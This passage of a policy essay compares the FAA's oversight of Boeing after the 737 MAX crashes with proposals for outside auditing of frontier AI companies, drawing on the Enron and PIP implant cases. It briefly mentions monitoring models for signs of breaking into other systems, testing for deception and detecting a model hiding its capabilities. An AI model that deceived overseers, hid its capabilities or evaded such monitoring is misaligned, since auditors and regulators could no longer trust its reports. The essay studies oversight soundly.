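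In its 2015 settlement, Boeing promised the FAA a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. The FAA audited the system once, in June 2021, six months after Boeing had implemented it, and found no violations. Boeing's representatives told the inspector general's staff that quality problems found in the factory did not reach the system. Boeing handled them in a separate, unconnected quality system. Employees had similarly told the expert panel they thought the new system should run alongside the existing ones without disturbing them.

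In April 2024 the FAA made safety management mandatory for aircraft manufacturers, which have until May 2027 to put it in place. The deadline is about 12 years after Boeing's original promise. The FAA also said that year that Boeing's safety culture had to change, and Boeing submitted its improvement plan on May 30.

### Alternating weeks

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, effective June 1, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*. The FAA was slower to restore Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, having told senators that it would first make sure Boeing's production system was stable. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks.

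On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that production quality findings over eight months had been comparable whether the FAA or Boeing issued the certificates. Three days later, it returned responsibility for issuing all 737 MAX and 787 certificates to Boeing.

This comparison was much better than the 2023 attempt. It is also the closest anyone has come to a fair test of delegation, because Boeing's representatives and the FAA's inspectors checked the same types of aircraft from the same factories in the same months. If Boeing's representatives had been ignoring defects, they should have reported fewer than the inspectors did.

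The test was still easy for Boeing to pass, because the company knew which weeks were its own, knew that the FAA was comparing the results and wanted the authority back. The announcement contains no figures, so outsiders can't check how close the "comparable" results were. Counts of ordinary defects are also weak evidence about rare, dangerous ones. If each side had certified 200 aircraft without missing a serious fault, the true rate of missed serious faults could still have been as high as about 1.5%.

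The trial also cannot show how the representatives will behave when a delivery is late and the FAA is no longer making comparisons. Before 2019, Boeing could present an aircraft for inspection at any time, which left its representatives open to pressure when they were short of time. The FAA introduced scheduling rules when it took over. The July announcement does not mention whether those rules will protect Boeing's own representatives.

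Still, the FAA had good reasons for the decision. Its own inspectors had certified the aircraft with the missing bolts, so the final check was a poor place to concentrate inspectors. In 2025 the FAA said that sharing the task would let more inspectors watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends. If it does, an inspector is more likely to see an open door plug before the cabin wall covers it. View from the Wing goes further, arguing that the trial suggests the FAA would add no safety value by issuing the certificates itself. That is a fair reading for routine final inspections, but the trial didn't test anyone's judgment about a new design.

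The FAA has kept some control over production. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Boeing must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from its new 737 assembly line or build them faster. The FAA also fined Boeing $3.1 million for 737 production and safety violations, though *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public was slow to learn that Boeing had paid. By November 2026 the inspector general was examining how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* on the German trade site airliners.de.

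### Approving new designs

The MAX 7, a smaller version of the aircraft that crashed, is a better test of the reforms than the airworthiness certificates, because Boeing needed the FAA to approve its design. The FAA approved it on August 3, 2026, after what it called almost a decade of review. It said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments and the way the aircraft alerts its crew. For the original MAX, the FAA had delegated the flight-control plans to Boeing, and later the MCAS safety documents.

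Congress limited delegation in the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, and the MAX 7's certification process suggests that the FAA now keeps more of the critical work. The FAA also required Boeing to change the flight-control software and the alerting system, and to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure. It held up the aircraft for years over these problems, which an agency that wanted only to please Boeing would not have done.

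But "performed or directly reviewed" could cover very different degrees of independence. An FAA engineer who tests a system may find something Boeing missed, whereas one who reviews Boeing's analysis may accept a mistaken assumption in it. The account is also the FAA's own, and Congress and the press watched the MAX 7 throughout, as they won't with the next ordinary aircraft. Ostrower reports in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* that the larger MAX 10 had its final FAA meeting before design approval on October 16.

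Some of the rules behind the MAX's approval have not changed. The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations in the Department of Transportation OIG's 2021 audit, but two were still open more than five years later. One is to update the Changed Product Rule, which determines how far a modified aircraft must meet modern requirements, so that it addresses new technology and exceptions. That rule helped Boeing add MCAS to a 1960s airframe and certify the result as a 737. The other is to set clear procedures for the FAA group that evaluates pilot training, including formal records of what it approves. Such records matter because an FAA official agreed to leave MCAS out of the flight manual after reading an email from Boeing.

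The FAA has moved faster on a proposal to make certification cheaper. In June 2026 it proposed changes to its design standards for airliners and their engines. It describes the changes as deregulatory and expects them to save manufacturers time and money while keeping aircraft at least as safe. They would reduce the number of exemptions and "special conditions", the extra requirements the agency writes for unusual designs. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* explains that many of the changes concern cabin interiors and engine controls, and that they often match European standards.

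Most of the proposal looks harmless, and a standard for a common feature is better than a new exemption each time. It does not hand any more decisions to Boeing. But each special condition also makes an FAA engineer examine something unfamiliar, and on the MAX nobody at the FAA did that for MCAS until it was too late. The agency should be more careful about removing special conditions until the rule on modified aircraft is fixed.

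Boeing also still makes the first judgment about problems that appear after approval. On two Southwest flights, a bird strike set off a device in a MAX engine and smoke entered the aircraft. Boeing's safety review board decided that the first incident, on a flight that returned to Havana, was not a safety concern. In the second, near New Orleans in December 2023, smoke entered the cockpit and a pilot had trouble seeing past the colleague beside him, though nobody was reported hurt. Boeing told the FAA that this incident did not meet its criteria for a safety issue, then changed its mind three days later. The inspector general has urged the FAA to do more about the problem, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

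### Independence on four measures

A checker's independence depends largely on who appoints and pays the checker, who sees the data and who can stop the product. The table compares Boeing's aircraft before and after the reforms with the Therac-25 and the Macondo well at the time of their accidents.

| | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | Who sees the data | Who can stop the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
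| Boeing aircraft, 2017 | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing; the FAA mostly saw what Boeing sent | The FAA |
| Boeing aircraft, 2026 | Boeing proposes, the FAA approves | Boeing | Boeing, with more duties to disclose; more direct FAA review of critical systems | The FAA |
| Therac-25, 1985 | The government | The government | AECL, which did not tell hospitals about each other's accidents | The FDA |
| Macondo well, 2010 | The government | The government | BP; MMS mostly saw what BP sent | MMS |

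The officials who oversaw the Therac-25 and the Macondo well were more independent than Boeing's representatives have ever been, judged by who appointed and paid them, and their oversight still failed. The MMS official who approved BP's deeper cement plug could have refused, but the Commission considered him inadequately trained. The decision to break up MMS addressed the conflict between collecting revenue and enforcing safety, but a separate safety agency could approve the same request just as quickly if its staff were no better trained.

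The most reliable repair to the Therac-25 was the added hardware protection, which can stop the beam even if the manufacturer misjudges its software and the regulator accepts that judgment. Boeing repaired MCAS by changing the software to compare readings from the two sensors already on the aircraft. Each repair addressed a specific danger, but neither made the people who check the next product more independent.

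In aviation, the gains that have lasted best are the ones Congress wrote into law. The FAA cannot legally give Boeing back the final say over who represents the agency. In 2024 Congress extended through 2028 the funding for the FAA's work approving these representatives, but cut the agency's briefings on it from one every 90 days to two a year. The independent review of pilot training is also required by law.

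The FAA chose to take over the final inspections and could give them up whenever it wanted. It nearly did so in 2023, even though the evidence it relied on weighed against the change, until the door plug blew out. Boeing has paid its representatives under every version of the system. As long as it does, the FAA needs to investigate complaints about pressure on them quickly, which it was still failing to do in 2024.

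## Outside auditors for AI companies

Boeing still pays the people who certify its aircraft, even after Congress rewrote the rules. Under most proposals for outside checks on frontier AI companies, the company would likewise choose its checker, and often pay it. The proposals differ more in what the checker may see, who receives the results, and whether anyone can hold back a model because of them.

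### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page accord. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of checks. Each company sets up controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for signs that they might break into other systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

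National Law Review points out that the accord has no rules on an auditor's qualifications, methods or independence. The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. In practice the company picks the auditor without government approval, presumably pays it and decides what to show it. The auditor reports to the board committee and cannot stop a release.

Another problem is that the accord has auditors judge whether controls are "operating as intended", without examining the company's intentions. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do with the data it received. An auditor who kept to the accord's wording could approve well-run controls that guard against the wrong danger.

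Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn toward lighter regulation, since in June Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine models before release. On October 4, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to report, until around February 1, 2027. Its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, told CNBC after the first meeting that the group had "set out a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

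The task force has so far said more about incidents than about auditors. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that in October it was considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton's example was Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests that summer. On November 12 the task force made a gentler recommendation, that agencies limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that companies would report more of them. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this to an unnamed official quoted by Bloomberg. Clayton also said at that meeting that he was working on common standards with the companies and that others might join the accord.

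### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei promised on September 12 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

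Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. METR can't stop a release, but it can publish, and a warning published before the model came out could have considerable influence.

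Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterward. Outsiders can learn little from a favorable review by an evaluator in the lowest tier, because they can't know whether an unfavorable one would have been published.

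OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. All four are credible choices, but their access falls well short of an employee's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review limited to the tests OpenAI uses to look for behavior such as deception. Transluce will report to both OpenAI and the public.

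Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This closely resembles the arrangement at Boeing, where managers stood between the authorized representatives and the FAA's specialists. An employee worried about a model has little reason to approach an assessor who must tell the company.

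OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He hopes it will lead to something stronger. That seems right, and a pilot of a few weeks is a reasonable way to find out what goes wrong. Better terms in the second round would show that the program is getting stronger.

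### State and federal bills

The Decoder groups Illinois's SB 315 with California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic backed. In June Amodei wrote that such laws were no longer enough. He called for mandatory testing of models by qualified third parties for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw a model. He cited the FAA as an example. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower, because the government would need a judge's order to halt a model.

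Two California bills propose rules for AI auditors. Under the version of SB 813 pending in April 2026, a state commission would set standards for independent verification organizations and license them. An AI company could then volunteer for a check and receive some protection from liability if it passed. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, thinks making the check voluntary defeats its purpose, since a company under pressure from its rivals can opt out. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would publish information about them and collect complaints of misconduct.

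The federal FRONTIER Act, which Freedman and Hadfield support, would license verifiers nationwide. Licensing improves on the accord because someone other than the AI company decides who is fit to do the work. But the conflict of interest that corrupted the credit rating agencies would remain unless the government also assigned verifiers to companies.

### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

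An "audit" can mean anything from a week with a finished model to a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The first level matches best practice as of January 2026 and is proposed as a minimum for all frontier AI.

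Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks like an attempt at a second-level audit. Transluce's six weeks of work on one set of OpenAI's tests is narrower. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at the third or fourth level, so for now any audit of an AI company depends partly on the company's honesty.

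Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". Its standards would need government approval, and it could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a company they had audited. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for an auditor. Brundage and colleagues leave open who should pay the auditors, but they consider it urgent to find alternatives to payment by the audited company.

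METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organizations that OpenAI chose in November, had staff among the co-authors. The proposal could bring them more work but would also subject them to stricter oversight than they have now.

### A regulator run by the industry

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, prefers a model from finance. American brokerage firms must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes binding rules, inspects its more than 3,000 members and can fine or expel them. Members' fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days.

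For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require the largest developers to join a similar body, probably the Frontier Model Forum. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. If a model scored above a set level on a test for biological risk, the company would have to run further tests before releasing it. The body could suspend a model whose maker skipped them. It could audit companies itself or send in outside auditors. Because every large developer would have to join, none would be at a competitive disadvantage for being careful.

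This is the strongest proposal on paper, since it combines expertise with the power to stop a release. Thomas concedes that FINRA has had scandals. It and its predecessor failed to catch the fraud of Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq exchange. He also concedes that an AI body with perhaps a dozen members would concentrate power, but thinks the government could watch so few companies more closely. But FINRA loses almost nothing by expelling one broker out of 3,000, while a body that suspended OpenAI's main model would be acting against one of its largest funders, which would also have a representative on its board. Much would depend on whether the supervising agency was willing to use its power to step in, which the FAA also had over Boeing.

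The table compares the main arrangements. The entry for SB 813 reflects the April version.

| | Who picks the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | Who gets the results | Can the checker stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | No rule | No rule | A committee of the company's board | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR itself, if it keeps to its past policy | About what Anthropic's risk staff see, with exceptions | The public, with some redactions | No |
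| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI | No common rule | Varies; some assessors see only approved material and staff | OpenAI and, at least for Transluce's review, the public | No |
| SB 813 | The company, among licensed bodies | Probably the company | Depends on the state commission's standards | Depends on the same standards | No, but it can withhold verification |
| Brundage and colleagues | The company, under standard terms | Undecided | Model internals, training records, governance records, staff | The board, the public in summary, sometimes regulators | No |
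| Thomas's industry body | The body | All members, through fees | Whatever the body's rules require | The body and its supervising agency | Yes |

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron for 16 years. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether Enron's accounting was too risky for them to keep it as a client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. In March Andersen removed one of its accounting experts, Carl Bass, from his role in overseeing the audit. He had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Enron had complained about him. Enron admitted in November that it had overstated its profits by more than $500 million over four years, and filed for bankruptcy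 in December.

The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was about half of 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. Andersen could have afforded to lose Enron, but the partners in Houston who ran the account would have felt the loss much more. So an auditor with many clients can still face this pressure if one client matters a great deal to the people doing the work. Bass's removal is also a good reason to object when OpenAI approves individual members of an assessment team.

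Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for Brundage and colleagues' auditor of auditors. The SEC appoints the board's members. The board inspects accounting firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies.

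Listed companies still pay their auditors, and many audits are still poor. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. The board has also had trouble with its own independence. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of audits the board planned to inspect, with the help of former board employees it had hired. KPMG paid $50 million to settle the case in 2019.

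Even so, the public knows roughly how often these audits fall short because somebody checks them. Nobody produces such a figure for evaluations of AI models. The ban on consulting is also relevant to AI evaluators. Goodfire will use its tools at OpenAI partly to "debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment", so it would help fix the models it assesses. Accenture's AI business Faculty is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and Accenture also sells services built on Claude. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but it gains when customers trust Claude.

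### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. PIP needed a certificate from a notified body to sell them in the European Union, so it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. TÜV reviewed the design documents and certified PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to keep every implant up to standard.

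TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times in about ten years, usually with notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder later told the police that his staff hid the evidence before the visits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

TÜV said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. A German patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong. As with the FAA and the MAX, the checker could follow the process and still miss the danger. A French appeals court nonetheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

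Stricter EU rules took full effect that year. Notified bodies, which manufacturers still choose and pay, must now make surprise visits at least once every five years and test samples. The authorities also supervise them more closely.

An auditor of an AI company also needs to find what the company didn't offer. METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems is closer to reading the invoices, since its staff may come across a worrying message or test result on their own. OpenAI's assessors get approved documents but no access to Slack, so their position is closer to TÜV's on an announced visit. Neither company has been caught in anything like PIP's fraud, but an outside check is supposed to work even when a company is dishonest.

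### Too few auditors and too few clients

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners, and said METR's six would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both companies sell testing.

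Krell is right about the scale. Anthropic has roughly 5,300 employees who own its shares, or nearly 900 for each METR evaluator, although most of them don't work on dangerous models. Auditors can get help from AI, as METR and Redwood did when they investigated the Hugging Face attack with only six days on site. But they reported that the AI agents they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Auditors may also rely on models made by the company they are auditing.

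Europe's experience with medical devices suggests that stricter rules can worsen a shortage of auditors. When the new rules took effect in 2021, only about 20 notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices, had qualified, fewer than half as many as under the old rules. In 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates for older devices. A law that required a full audit of every frontier model next year would probably cause long delays or hurried audits.

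The small number of clients is harder to fix than the small number of auditors. There may be only a dozen frontier developers, so an evaluator that offends two of them could lose much of its work. Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because an organization like METR still needs the companies' permission to study their best models. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Pooled fees, as at FINRA, would remove evaluators' financial dependence on the companies, but only a legal right of access would remove their dependence on the companies' permission.

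### No agreed standard, and the cost to small companies

An AI auditor can check whether a company did what it said it did but, unlike a financial auditor who can compare accounts with established accounting rules, has no agreed measure of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Schellman CEO*, a *Fortune* article, Desai (2026) warns that two developers could fulfill the accord with assessments of vastly different rigor. She adds that a customer may mistake a clean report on a narrow subject for an endorsement of the whole system.

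Auditors can be useful before a standard exists, which weakens the objection that there isn't one. Checking the company's factual claims would have exposed PIP, and might have brought Boeing's ten-second simulator result to the FAA's attention. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria where the company's are inadequate. That is sensible, but a company that dislikes the result will say, with some justification, that the auditor made up the rules.

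Desai also worries that expensive audits would shut out smaller developers, and thinks the requirements should match the risk. Thomas answers that a company building frontier models already spends billions of dollars on computing, so the cost of compliance hardly matters. This is true of the leading companies, but Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the best, which could include much cheaper models from smaller companies. Under the Brundage proposal, those companies would need only the first level of assurance, so their costs would depend mainly on how demanding that level becomes.

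Audit firms have a stake in these questions. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, as her article discloses. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor calls for rules on his own profession, arguing that they would protect careful auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. The argument is sound, and it also applied to Andersen's competitors in 2000. But established firms also benefit if the law requires audits and defines qualified auditors by the credentials those firms already hold. Those credentials mostly cover security procedures and internal controls, which take very different skills from detecting whether a model is hiding its capabilities.
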